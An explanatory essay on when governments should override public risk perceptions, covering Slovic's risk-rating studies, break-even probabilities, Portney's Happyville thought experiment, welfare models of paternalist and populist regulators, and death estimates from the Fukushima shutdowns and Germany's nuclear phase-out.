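# Overriding the public when it fears a risk too much and when it fears one too little, from nuclear power to AI

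## How experts and the public come to disagree about a risk

Risk experts have long argued that governments should not let public fear decide the future of nuclear reactors, while some specialists in catastrophic risks from AI argue that the public should worry more about them. The same kind of person may make both arguments, and it is not obvious that one principle can support both.

The argument about reactors is part of a wider dispute over whose estimate of a danger should guide the law. In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) concluded from psychological research that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policymakers should generally follow science instead. A policy is an *override* when it rests on an expert estimate of a risk that most of the public doesn't share. Governments can override the public by permitting something people fear,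 such as a reactor, or by restricting something people accept, such as driving without a seat belt. They can also campaign to change people's minds, as they have over smoking.

People *over-fear* a hazard when their concern exceeds what a given group of experts thinks the risk warrants, and they *under-fear* it when their concern falls short. Both terms require naming the experts, because experts disagree with each other. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), the economist Viscusi reported that American consumers put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 42 in 100, four to eight times the actual figure. According to Sunstein, however, the psychologist Paul Slovic counts smoking among the dangers that society takes too lightly. If Viscusi is right, the campaign against smoking led people to overestimate the risk and did some good as a result, since he estimated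 that smoking rates would rise by roughly 8 percent if people believed the scientists' number. Other campaigns, such as advertisements urging Americans to wear seat belts, had very little effect, and Viscusi's explanation is that they gave people no new information.

The word "fear" also causes confusion, because it can refer to at least three things that polls measure. A *belief* is how likely people think a harm is, a *worry* is how much it troubles them, and a *priority* is how high they rank it against other issues. Someone can believe a plane crash is very unlikely and still dread flying. In polls from autumn 2026, most Americans say they worry about AI but rank it low as a voting issue.

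### Rating thirty hazards

Much of the research on expert and lay judgment goes back to *Rating the Risks* (1979), in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked three lay groups and a small group of experts to judge the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were college students and members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and the Active Club (a service club). Each person ranked the 30 items, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so that a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

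All three lay groups thought motorcycles and handguns very risky and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. They disagreed about nuclear power, which League members and students ranked first of the 30 and Active Club members ranked eighth. The experts judged nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, but they were more concerned about electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays. The lay groups therefore feared one source of radiation more than the experts did and another less. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggested in *Facts vs. Fears* that the link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons may explain the contrast, since diagnostic X-rays carry similar risks without causing the same dread.

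The experts and the lay groups were partly answering different questions, so the differences between their rankings are not simply lay mistakes. *Rating the Risks* compared the ratings for 25 of the hazards with the best technical estimates of yearly deaths. The experts' ratings followed the death figures so closely (a correlation of .92) that "risk" seems to have meant annual fatalities to them. For the lay groups the correlation was only .50 to .62. The ratings of League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in normal and in disastrous years. Lay ratings therefore combined beliefs about a hazard with worry about it, which played little part in the experts' ratings.

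The study also found a large gap in belief. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. Some of the gap may exist because respondents counted later deaths, such as those from cancer, which the official figure left out, but it would take a great many later deaths to close it.

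### Judging causes of death

A year earlier, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, had tested only people's beliefs about how often different causes kill. They gave 111 students and 77 League members 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely and how many times more likely it was. Stroke killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. People could generally pick the bigger killer once it was at least twice as common, though their estimates of the ratio were often far off.

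In another experiment students learned that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly toll of the other 40 causes. Some of the results:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
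| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. A second group, which started from the figure of 1,000 deaths by electrocution, gave lower estimates for most causes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the two sets of estimates rose and fell together almost perfectly (a correlation of .98), so the pattern did not depend on the starting figure.

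Compared with other causes of death that were about as common, accidents, floods, tornadoes and cancer drew estimates that were too high, and asthma, diabetes, tuberculosis and heart disease drew estimates that were too low. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced much of this to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also measured how a local newspaper covered the 41 causes. Homicide was 23 percent less frequent than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. *Facts vs. Fears* adds that people's estimates closely followed the coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, even with the true death rates held constant, though Slovic and his co-authors warned that public interest may also shape the news. Subjects who received explicit instructions to avoid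 the bias could not correct their answers.

*Probability neglect* is a different mistake, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. Slovic and colleagues quote an advocate of nuclear power who complained that lay people talking about what might happen sometimes leave out the "might". Both habits can make people fear a risk too much, but availability can also make them fear it too little, when a hazard leaves nothing vivid to remember.

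### Whether the experts do better

Lay errors are well documented, but the claim that experts judge risks better has much less support. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, evaluated the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and the lay groups also differed in social and demographic ways known to affect judgments of risk, so a gap between them might have had nothing to do with expertise.

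Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, could find only one earlier study that had checked the accuracy of both experts and lay people. In that study, a 1985 paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, a mixed set of 15 experts came closer to the true death rates than the lay samples did. When Wright and colleagues tested insurance underwriters and university students, both groups ranked lethal events quite well, and the researchers questioned the common assumption that experts are better at judging how large a risk is.

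This criticism is strongest where experts have no death statistics to consult. They can look up how many people die of stroke, but they need judgment to estimate the risk of a rare failure in a complex system. *Facts vs. Fears* gives several examples of experts doing this poorly. In one experiment, people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major causes missing, and had to estimate how many failures the diagram left out. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience noticed the gaps hardly better than lay people. In another case, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study's margins of error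 were too narrow.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that neither side of the nuclear debate clearly had the more accurate view of the overall risk, and that removing the public from such decisions would be a mistake. Sunstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from Slovic's work, arguing that experts depend less on whichever incident comes to mind because they have more information. Each point seems right about some hazards. The case for using the experts' estimate instead of the public's is much stronger when experts base theirs on counted deaths than when they base it on a model of an accident nobody has seen. This holds whether the experts are more or less worried than the public.

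### The break-even probability

A better estimate does not settle what to do, because precautions cost something. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *H* its size, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *r* the share of the harm that the precaution removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pH*. With it, people pay *C* for certain and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. The precaution is worth having when

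*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* < *pH*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*H* from both sides leaves *C* < *prH*, and dividing by *rH* gives

*p* > *C*/(*rH*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. *C* and *H* must be in the same unit. The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 as no worse than a certain loss of $1, which a cautious person might dispute. If *C* is larger than *rH*, the break-even probability is above 1, so no probability of harm can justify the precaution.

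Someone who uses drain opener without rubber gloves may understand the risk perfectly well. Viscusi reports that consumers would pay 17 cents a bottle to avoid wearing the gloves. He calculated that wearing them is worth the bother only for someone who would value avoiding a hand burn at $5,000 or more. If gloves prevent every burn, those figures imply about one burn for every 29,000 bottles used without them.

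Suppose a safety system for a factory costs $2 million and would halve the damage from an accident that would otherwise cost $100 million. The break-even probability is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4 percent. If most of the public puts the chance of an accident at 10 percent and the engineers who study such factories put it at 1 percent, the system saves an expected $0.5 million by the engineers' estimate, which is less than it costs. Following the formula with that estimate means overruling the public and leaving the system out. If the estimates are reversed, the system saves an expected $5 million by the engineers' estimate, and following the formula means overruling the public by requiring a precaution that most people think is pointless.

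The threshold was 4 percent both times. The calculation doesn't include which side is more frightened, how worried people are or what priority they give the risk, because *p* is a belief about probability. Not every disagreement calls for an override, since the two sides need different policies only when the break-even probability falls between their estimates. If the public had said 20 percent and the engineers 10, both figures would have justified the system. If the engineers can say only that the chance is between 1 and 10 percent, the formula can't settle the question until someone decides how to treat that uncertainty.

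### The consistency test

People who argue for overriding the public seldom consider both its excessive fears and its insufficient ones, and it is easy for them to judge the public foolish only when its errors are inconvenient. Viscusi accused American regulators and courts of a similar inconsistency. He wrote that courts assumed consumers did not understand the dangers of products and so needed strong warnings, but also assumed that the same consumers would read and obey any warning that was bold enough. He asked for "a consistent behavioral reference point" instead of one that changes to suit the policy.

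One test for this fault is to ask whether the verdict would be the same if the public's error ran the other way. Suppose someone wants the government to license a reactor because the public's estimate of the probability of a serious accident is ten times that of nuclear engineers. Now suppose the engineers and the quality of their evidence are the same, but the public's estimate is a tenth of theirs, and the break-even probability again lies between the two. If the same person would now support a restriction that most people do not want, they are following a *direction-neutral rule*, one that does not depend on whether the public fears too much or too little. The test also applies to people who side with the public. To be consistent, someone who defers to the public's fear of reactors simply because most people share it must also defer to the public when most people are calm about AI.

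Someone who would override the public when it fears a risk too much but not when it fears one too little, or the reverse, does not necessarily have a double standard, but they need a reason other than the direction of the error. The consequences may differ, or the evidence may be weaker in one case. The overrides also affect people differently. Licensing a feared reactor exposes its neighbours to a risk they did not agree to, while restricting an accepted technology takes away something people want to use. Someone could trust the engineers' estimate in both cases and still think a government has more right to do one than the other.

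## A town that wrongly fears its drinking water

Even if the experts' estimate of a risk is excellent, a government still has to decide how much weight to give the public's estimate. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) used a thought experiment to separate that question from doubts about the experts. The reader plays the Director of Environmental Protection in Happyville, a community of 1,000 adults with an above-average cancer rate. The drinking water contains a naturally occurring substance that every resident believes may be causing the cancers. They insist on a very expensive treatment system, and the Director knows that each would pay $1,000 a year for it.

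The Director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. Several of them work for an activist group that campaigns against environmental causes of cancer. All ten find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They can't prove that it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on it. The Director has explained this skilfully and repeatedly, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

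Portney asked his readers how large the yearly benefits of removing the substance are. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which gives $1 million. Counting only the illness prevented gives zero. Portney then changed the story so that a factory had put the substance in the water and someone had sued it. Would a reader who answered $1 million also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages, even though the world's best assessors could find no evidence of harm?

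Someone could approve the treatment but reject the damages, because residents who buy treatment are spending their own money, while the factory would be paying for a harm that probably doesn't exist. But that reason rests on the residents' right to spend their money as they like, not on the $1,000 as a measure of how much the water hurts them. It is also weaker in a real town, where people disagree. *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (Salanié and Treich, 2005) points out that perceptions of a risk vary within the population as well as between the public and the experts. If 600 residents feared the water and 400 believed the assessors, a levy on everyone would make the 400 pay for the others' mistake.

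Portney's story covers only a public that fears a risk too much, by the assessors' standard. In the reversed town, the substance causes cancer and all ten assessors agree that it does, but the residents are sure their water is fine and would pay nothing to treat it. They distrust officials as much as the people of Happyville do, so warnings have no effect.

### The populist and the paternalist

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) turned Portney's puzzle into an economic model with two kinds of Director. Both want to maximise social welfare, but they calculate it from different beliefs. The *populist* uses the citizens' beliefs about the water, and the *paternalist* uses his own. A populist would invest in cleaning the water because the citizens believe this would prevent cancers. More surprisingly, a paternalist may invest too, although he is certain that the water is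 harmless. He has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation, and people change their behaviour when they believe their water is dangerous.

Residents who fear their tap water may buy bottled water instead. *Risk Perceptions of Arsenic in Tap Water and Consumption of Bottled Water* found that people who gave a higher probability of harm from their tap water spent more on bottled water. If the tap water is safe, most of that money is wasted, and a clean-up that gets people drinking tap water again saves it.

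Suppose each adult in Happyville thinks the tap water carries a 2 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer every year, half from drinking it and half from cooking and washing with it. If residents value avoiding a fatal cancer at $5 million, each would pay $500 a year to remove either half of the risk. Bottled water costs $300 a year, so they all buy it for drinking and use the tap for everything else. A treatment plant would save each resident the $300 spent on bottled water and remove the remaining risk they perceive, which they would pay $500 to avoid. If they would also pay $200 a year to stop worrying, the total is Portney's $1,000.

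The populist counts all of this and estimates the benefit to the town at $1 million a year. The paternalist knows that the plant would prevent no cancers. If he also ignores the worry, he counts only the savings on bottled water, which come to $300,000 a year. Both Directors would build a plant that costs $250,000 a year, but only the populist would build one that costs $600,000.

In the reversed town, the 2 in 10,000 risk is real, and one resident dies of it every five years on average. Nobody worries or buys bottled water. The populist sees no benefit in a plant and wouldn't build one at any price. The paternalist sees a benefit of $1,000 per adult, or $1 million a year, and builds the $600,000 plant, charging each resident $600 for something they all think is pointless.

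| | Harmless water that residents fear | Dangerous water that residents trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of fatal cancer, as residents see it | 2 in 10,000 | None |
| True yearly risk | None | 2 in 10,000 |
| Plant's yearly benefit to the populist | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Plant's yearly benefit to the paternalist, ignoring worry | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Plant's yearly benefit to the paternalist, counting worry | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

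Each Director follows a direction-neutral rule, because each relies on the same group's beliefs in both towns. Consistency alone therefore can't show which of them is right. A paternalist also doesn't always oppose the public. If the plant costs $250,000, he gives the people of Happyville what they want, though for a reason they would reject.

That reason is strange because the $300,000 comes entirely from changing what residents believe. An empty building with a sign saying "water treatment" would save just as many bottles and cost much less. Most people would think it wrong for a Director to put one up, but the welfare calculation doesn't rule it out. The benefit also depends on residents trusting the plant. Portney's residents reject everything officials tell them about the water, yet they would pay for treatment, so they must expect to believe that it works. People in a real town with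 that much distrust might keep buying bottles after the plant opened.

### When the direction of the error makes no difference

In *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, Salanié and Treich (2002) had already studied the general problem of a regulator whose beliefs differ from those of the people he regulates. They found that in many situations, how much the disagreement changes the best policy depends on how far apart the two beliefs are, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

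A small example shows how this can happen. Let *x* be how much tap water someone drinks, and suppose that it is worth *ax* − *x*²/2 dollars to them, so that each extra glass is worth a little less than the one before. Each unit does *h* dollars of expected harm, but the drinker believes it does *k* dollars. The drinker chooses the *x* that maximises *ax* − *x*²/2 − *kx*, which is *x* = *a* − *k*. Their true welfare is *ax* − *x*²/2 − *hx*, and putting *a* − *k* in place of *x* gives

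(*a* − *h*)²/2 − (*k* − *h*)²/2

The first term is what someone with the right belief would get, and the second is the loss from being wrong. Because the gap between *k* and *h* is squared, the loss is the same whether the drinker's belief is too high or too low by a given amount.

Let *a* be 10 and *h* be 3. Someone who knows the true harm drinks 7 units and has a welfare of $24.50. Someone who thinks the harm is 5 drinks only 5 units, and someone who thinks it is 1 drinks 9. Both have a welfare of $22.50. A treatment plant that removed all the harm, and that everyone trusted, would raise each person's welfare to $50. The plant is worth $27.50 to either of the mistaken drinkers and $25.50 to the one who was right, so a mistake in either direction raises its value by $2.

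Mistaken beliefs about a risk can also weaken the case for a policy. Suppose the Director is considering laying pipes to new homes without treating the water. Each new customer gains $24.50 if they understand the risk and $22.50 if they misjudge it, so he should be willing to spend less on pipes when people fear the water either too much or too little. Salanié and Treich derived the necessary and sufficient condition under which a larger gap between beliefs always reduces how much the regulator does.

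The two losses in the example are equal because the value of an extra glass falls at a steady rate and each glass does the same harm. If a few glasses were harmless and many were deadly, people who underestimated the danger would lose far more than people who overestimated it by the same amount. The two losses can also differ when people face a yes-or-no choice. In Happyville, the mistake about drinking water wastes $300 per adult on bottles. In the reversed town, adults fail to spend $300 each on bottles that would prevent $500 of harm, and so lose $200 each. An error too small to change anyone's choice does no harm apart from worry.

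The result concerns only the adjustment that the Director makes because people are mistaken, so a fearful town and a complacent one may still need different policies. He still has to start from the true risk, which is why the paternalist's benefit is so much larger in the reversed town. The result is useful to the wider argument about overriding the public mainly because it describes a regulator who responds to both kinds of mistake in the same way without ignoring either.

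Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, objected that Salanié and Treich's 2009 model leaves out people's tendency to take more risks once they feel safer. They cite research in which drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, followed the car in front more closely, and had no fewer accidents per hour on the road. They also cite Viscusi's conclusion that child-proof caps, which American regulators required from 1972, led to 3,500 additional painkiller poisonings of young children a year. In their own model, people underestimate risks, especially medium-sized ones. Making an environment look and be less safe can then help people by pushing them towards choices they judge more accurately.

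This matters most when people underestimate a risk but still pay some attention to it. The residents of the reversed town already drink as much tap water as they like, so a plant can't make them more careless, but a safety measure can have that effect on drivers or people in an epidemic. In *Public and private incentives for self-protection* (2020), Salanié and Treich themselves model this response. In their model, masks protect other people from the wearer but also lead people to go out more often, which raises everyone's risk of infection. A regulator who thinks the public is too calm therefore can't assume that a safety measure will deliver its full benefit.

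### Fear as a harm in itself

Fear makes the residents worse off even if the water is safe, and a paternalist who counts only bottles ignores that harm. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) presents a framework in which well-being depends on both objective and perceived risk. This is still a kind of paternalism. In an earlier paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), Johansson-Stenman assumed that policy should serve people's expected welfare and not their preferences. A Director who follows him counts the residents' worry as a harm, but doesn't count the cancers they wrongly expect.

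In Happyville this raises the paternalist's benefit from $300,000 to $500,000, so he would now build a plant that cost $400,000. There is some reason to think that such worry does harm. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who co-wrote a study of attitudes to drinking water around the world, says in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Public trust in drinking water safety* that mistrust of safe water has negative consequences, including stress.

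However, counting fear rewards people for spreading it. If a campaigner frightened the residents so badly that they would each pay $600 a year to stop worrying, the benefit would rise to $900,000, and the paternalist would have to build the $600,000 plant even though the water had not changed. The plant also might not be the best way to reduce the fear. Johansson-Stenman also gives rules for when a government should pay for information that corrects people's beliefs. An information campaign that convinced everyone in Happyville would save the same $500,000 in bottles and worry as the plant. Portney ruled this out by making his residents impossible to persuade, but in many real cases persuasion is the first thing to try.

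The residents of the reversed town suffer no distress from a danger they don't believe in, so counting fear adds nothing to the benefit of cleaning their water. But it makes warning them less attractive. If a warning worked, each resident would spend $300 on bottles to avoid $500 of harm, a gain of $200, but would then suffer $200 of worry about the water they still cooked and washed with. The warning would therefore have no net benefit, while a plant built without telling anyone why would still yield the full $1 million. Counting fear gives the Director a reason for secrecy in this town, just as counting bottles gave him a reason to put up an empty building in the other. Objecting to both requires a principle about honesty, because the welfare calculation doesn't include one.

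Some people may be calm about a risk partly because they prefer to be. The economist Schwardmann modelled people who deny a health risk to themselves, which makes them less anxious now but leads them to take too few precautions. In his model, tax-funded subsidies for prevention improve welfare, so denial can leave people worse off overall even though they benefit from the calm.

Perceived risk matters to Johansson-Stenman for another reason, and this one applies whether people fear a risk too much or too little. People who misjudge a risk make choices that harm themselves, and a tax can correct this, as with a tax on fatty food. If a unit of water does $3 of harm, a drinker who thinks it does $1 would drink the right amount if it carried a $2 tax, while one who thinks it does $5 would need a $2 subsidy. The size of the correction depends only on the gap between believed and actual harm, but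 the government takes money from the first drinker and gives it to the second. Residents of Happyville would also save $300 each on bottles by going back to the tap, but the subsidy would still have to exceed $200 a year before any of them did so, and they would probably stay frightened.

### Whether the Director knows the true risk

All of these calculations depend on the Director being right about the water. Portney made him as reliable as he could by giving him ten experts who all agree, including some from the side that would most like to find a danger. Real officials rarely have such reliable advice. The economist Robert Pollak's 1998 paper on cost-benefit analysis has "imagined risks" in its title, but someone has to decide which risks are imagined. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, citing Pollak and Portney, warn against calling people's beliefs irrational merely because they differ from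 the experts'. They say that distrust of experts is a feature of democratic societies and is sometimes sound.

Distrust of drinking water is common. The study *Self-Reported Anticipated Harm from Drinking Water Across 141 Countries* used a poll of 148,585 people and found that 52.3 percent of adults expected serious harm from drinking water within the next two years. In the United States the figure was 39 percent. One of the strongest predictors was how corrupt people thought their public institutions were, which suggests that many were judging the people in charge of the water as well as the water. That can be a reasonable way to judge a danger one can't see or taste, and it can give the right answer. In Flint, Michigan, lead from old pipes got into the tap water after 2014, while officials assured residents that it was safe. Northwestern University's *Public trust in drinking water safety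 is low globally* quotes one of the researchers, who says that the people of Flint were "spot on" to distrust their water.

Residents may also know things about themselves that the experts don't. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) compares a planner who imposes one choice on everyone with a planner who lets people choose, and finds that either can do better. In its breast cancer example, a patient may estimate her own risk from facts that the guidelines for preventive treatment leave out. Similarly, a Director who tests water at the treatment works could be right about the town's average risk and wrong about a house with lead pipes. An expert estimate of the average risk is a weaker reason to override residents when their individual risks differ a great deal.

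How much people believe experts may depend on what they think the experts want. *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* discusses a 2003 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumes that safety regulators care more about safety than most people do. If such a regulator only warns people about a product instead of banning it, they may infer that it isn't very dangerous. By this reasoning, the Director of the reversed town would struggle to get a warning taken seriously. The Director of Happyville should find it easy to reassure people, since someone so cautious would be unlikely to call dangerous water safe. Happyville's residents remain unconvinced, which makes more sense if they suspect officials of being dishonest or incompetent than if they think them too careful.

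A Director who admits he might be wrong can still use the break-even formula to compare costs and benefits. Suppose the plant costs $600,000 and he thinks the people of Happyville might be right about the 2 in 10,000 risk. Ignoring their worry, the plant is certain to save each adult $300 in bottled water and is worth another $500 per adult if they are right, so he should build it only if he thinks the chance that they are right is above 60 percent. If he counts the worry, the chance need only be above 20 percent. In the reversed town, the plant is worth $1,000 per adult if the experts are right and nothing if they are wrong, so he should build it if he is more than 60 percent sure that they are right. Portney's ten assessors would easily persuade him to refuse the first plant and build the second, but officials with a record like Flint's might not persuade him.

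## Nuclear power and the cost of public fear

Portney had to invent a town whose experts were almost certainly right. Many supporters of nuclear power think that real governments have faced the same choice for decades, and people who argue about AI often borrow the example. The supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. Reactors kill far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, oil or gas.
2. Most of the public believes that reactors are much more dangerous than this.
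3. Governments closed reactors, or declined to build them, because of what the public believed.
4. Fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity and killed more people than the reactors would have.

They conclude that governments should have followed the experts' estimate instead. The experts are nuclear engineers, who estimate how often reactors fail, and economists and health researchers, who compare the harm from different fuels. There is good evidence that the public once thought nuclear power was riskier than these experts did, since two of the three lay groups in *Rating the Risks* ranked it the riskiest of 30 hazards. The other claims need more checking.

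### Deaths per unit of electricity

In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Our World in Data imagines a European town that uses one terawatt-hour of electricity a year, all from a single source. The third column converts the site's death rates into the average time between deaths.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Average time between deaths in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 2 weeks |
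| Oil | 18 | 3 weeks |
| Gas | 3 | 4 months |
| Hydropower | 1 | 1 year |
| Wind | 0.04 | 25 years |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 33 years |
| Solar | 0.02 | 50 years |

According to Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026), the fossil fuel death rates come from a 2007 study by Markandya and Wilkinson, and the wind and solar rates come from a database of accidents that Sovacool and colleagues analysed in 2016. Our World in Data calculated the nuclear rate itself from the death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima.

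Researchers calculate most of the coal deaths from the amount of pollution and its estimated effect on death rates, rather than counting them. A plant with good filters would therefore kill fewer people than the table suggests, and a dirty one would kill more. Olano notes in *Chart*, a feature for Canary Media, that the figures leave out deaths from climate change, which would make fossil fuels look worse if included.

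The nuclear rate depends heavily on the estimated death toll from Chernobyl. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1960s, so 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour implies about 3,000 deaths. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl among the people most exposed, and a year later Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 fatal cancers. Greenpeace's very pessimistic figure would raise the nuclear rate to about 1 death per terawatt-hour. Nuclear power would then be about as deadly as hydropower and much deadlier than wind, but still three times safer than gas and 25 times safer than coal.

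### Dearer electricity after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and caused three of its reactors to melt down. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied over 30 percent of Japan's electricity, and power companies made up for most of the loss by burning imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because of the higher prices. They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Before the accident, some regions got 44 percent of their electricity from reactors and others got almost none, so prices later rose by different amounts and at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had hardly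 used nuclear power. Each increase needed government approval and depended on the companies' costs rather than household demand, so the researchers could treat the regional differences as a natural experiment.

They first found that a 10 percent rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3 percent, after a delay of around two months because people learned the new price from their bills. They then found that each extra day below freezing raised mortality by about 0.7 percent compared with a mild day. Finally, they found that cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive, but only at temperatures below freezing, and that the extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease. Both results are what one would expect if people were heating their homes less.

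After the accident, cold killed about 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities. Neidell and colleagues attribute 320 of those annual deaths to higher electricity prices, or 1,280 over four years. Because the cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, the researchers estimate that higher prices caused over 4,500 deaths nationally in that period. They compare this with a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation up to March 2015, and conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did.

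That conclusion depends on the national figure of 4,500, because the radiation and evacuation deaths add up to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 in the cities studied. To reach the national figure, the researchers had to assume that the rest of Japan had the same weather and responded to prices in the same way, although the city they studied in Hokkaido has about 2,000 freezing hours a year and those in the Tokyo region have about 43. But they didn't count deaths from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown could have caused more deaths than they estimate.

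It is also hard to say how much of the shutdown was due to public fear. Neidell and colleagues say that the accident revived the anti-nuclear movement, but the accident also showed that a tsunami could disable a plant's backup power. Even a government that ignored public opinion would probably have closed some reactors to inspect them. Fear caused only the deaths that resulted from keeping safe reactors closed longer than those inspections required.

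The evacuation deaths are even harder to attribute. Many of the dead were elderly or ill people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes. Someone who thinks the evacuation was far too large will attribute these deaths to fear, though officials gave the orders. Neidell and colleagues attribute them to the accident, which also seems fair, because nobody has to evacuate a town when a gas plant breaks down. The projection of 130 radiation deaths can't settle the matter, because it estimates deaths with the evacuation, not how many there would have been without it.

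### Germany's phase-out

Germany's decision to close reactors is a clearer example of policy following the public, because Germany had no accident of its own. Months before Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the accident it reversed course and closed about half of its nuclear capacity. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the policy.

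In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the closures by comparing two simulations, one with the closed reactors still running and one without them. For both, they used a machine learning model trained on hourly data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019. The model predicted how much each plant would produce given the demand for electricity, the price of fuel, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid.

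Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly. The researchers put the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly because more people died from breathing polluted air. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, gave higher figures of about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. The size of the range depends on how much money one assigns to a death, but harm to people's health was the main cost in both versions.

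Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that a policymaker would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. This is the availability heuristic again, and it would lead people to fear reactors too much and coal too little.

Both studies are about reactors that already existed. Neidell and colleagues point out that such reactors are cheap to run, while new ones are expensive to build. A government may refuse to build a reactor simply because of the price, and the money might save more lives if spent on wind farms. The evidence that public fear killed people is therefore much stronger for countries that closed working reactors than for countries that never ordered any.

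### How well the experts predicted accidents

Nuclear engineers have made confident mistakes too. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a given American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. His team listed the ways a reactor's parts could fail, estimated how likely each failure was, and combined the estimates.

In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's general method but thought its margins of error were too narrow, and couldn't tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, stopped treating the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling,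 and about half of the core melted. American power reactors had run for a total of about 500 reactor-years by then. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor had been right, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 1 in 40.

Reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The study's rate implies about one core melt in that time. Three major accidents at large power stations (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) severely damaged the cores of five reactors. That is one damaged reactor for every 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident for every 6,700. Including core damage at some smaller and earlier reactors would make these rates higher.

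The comparison is somewhat unfair to the study, which covered American designs and not the kind of reactor at Chernobyl. Chance could also explain some of the gap, because a process that produces one accident on average will produce three or more about 8 percent of the time. But Fukushima exposed a weakness in calculations like the study's. If two backup generators each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only one time in ten thousand, but the failures aren't independent if a single wave can flood both generators.

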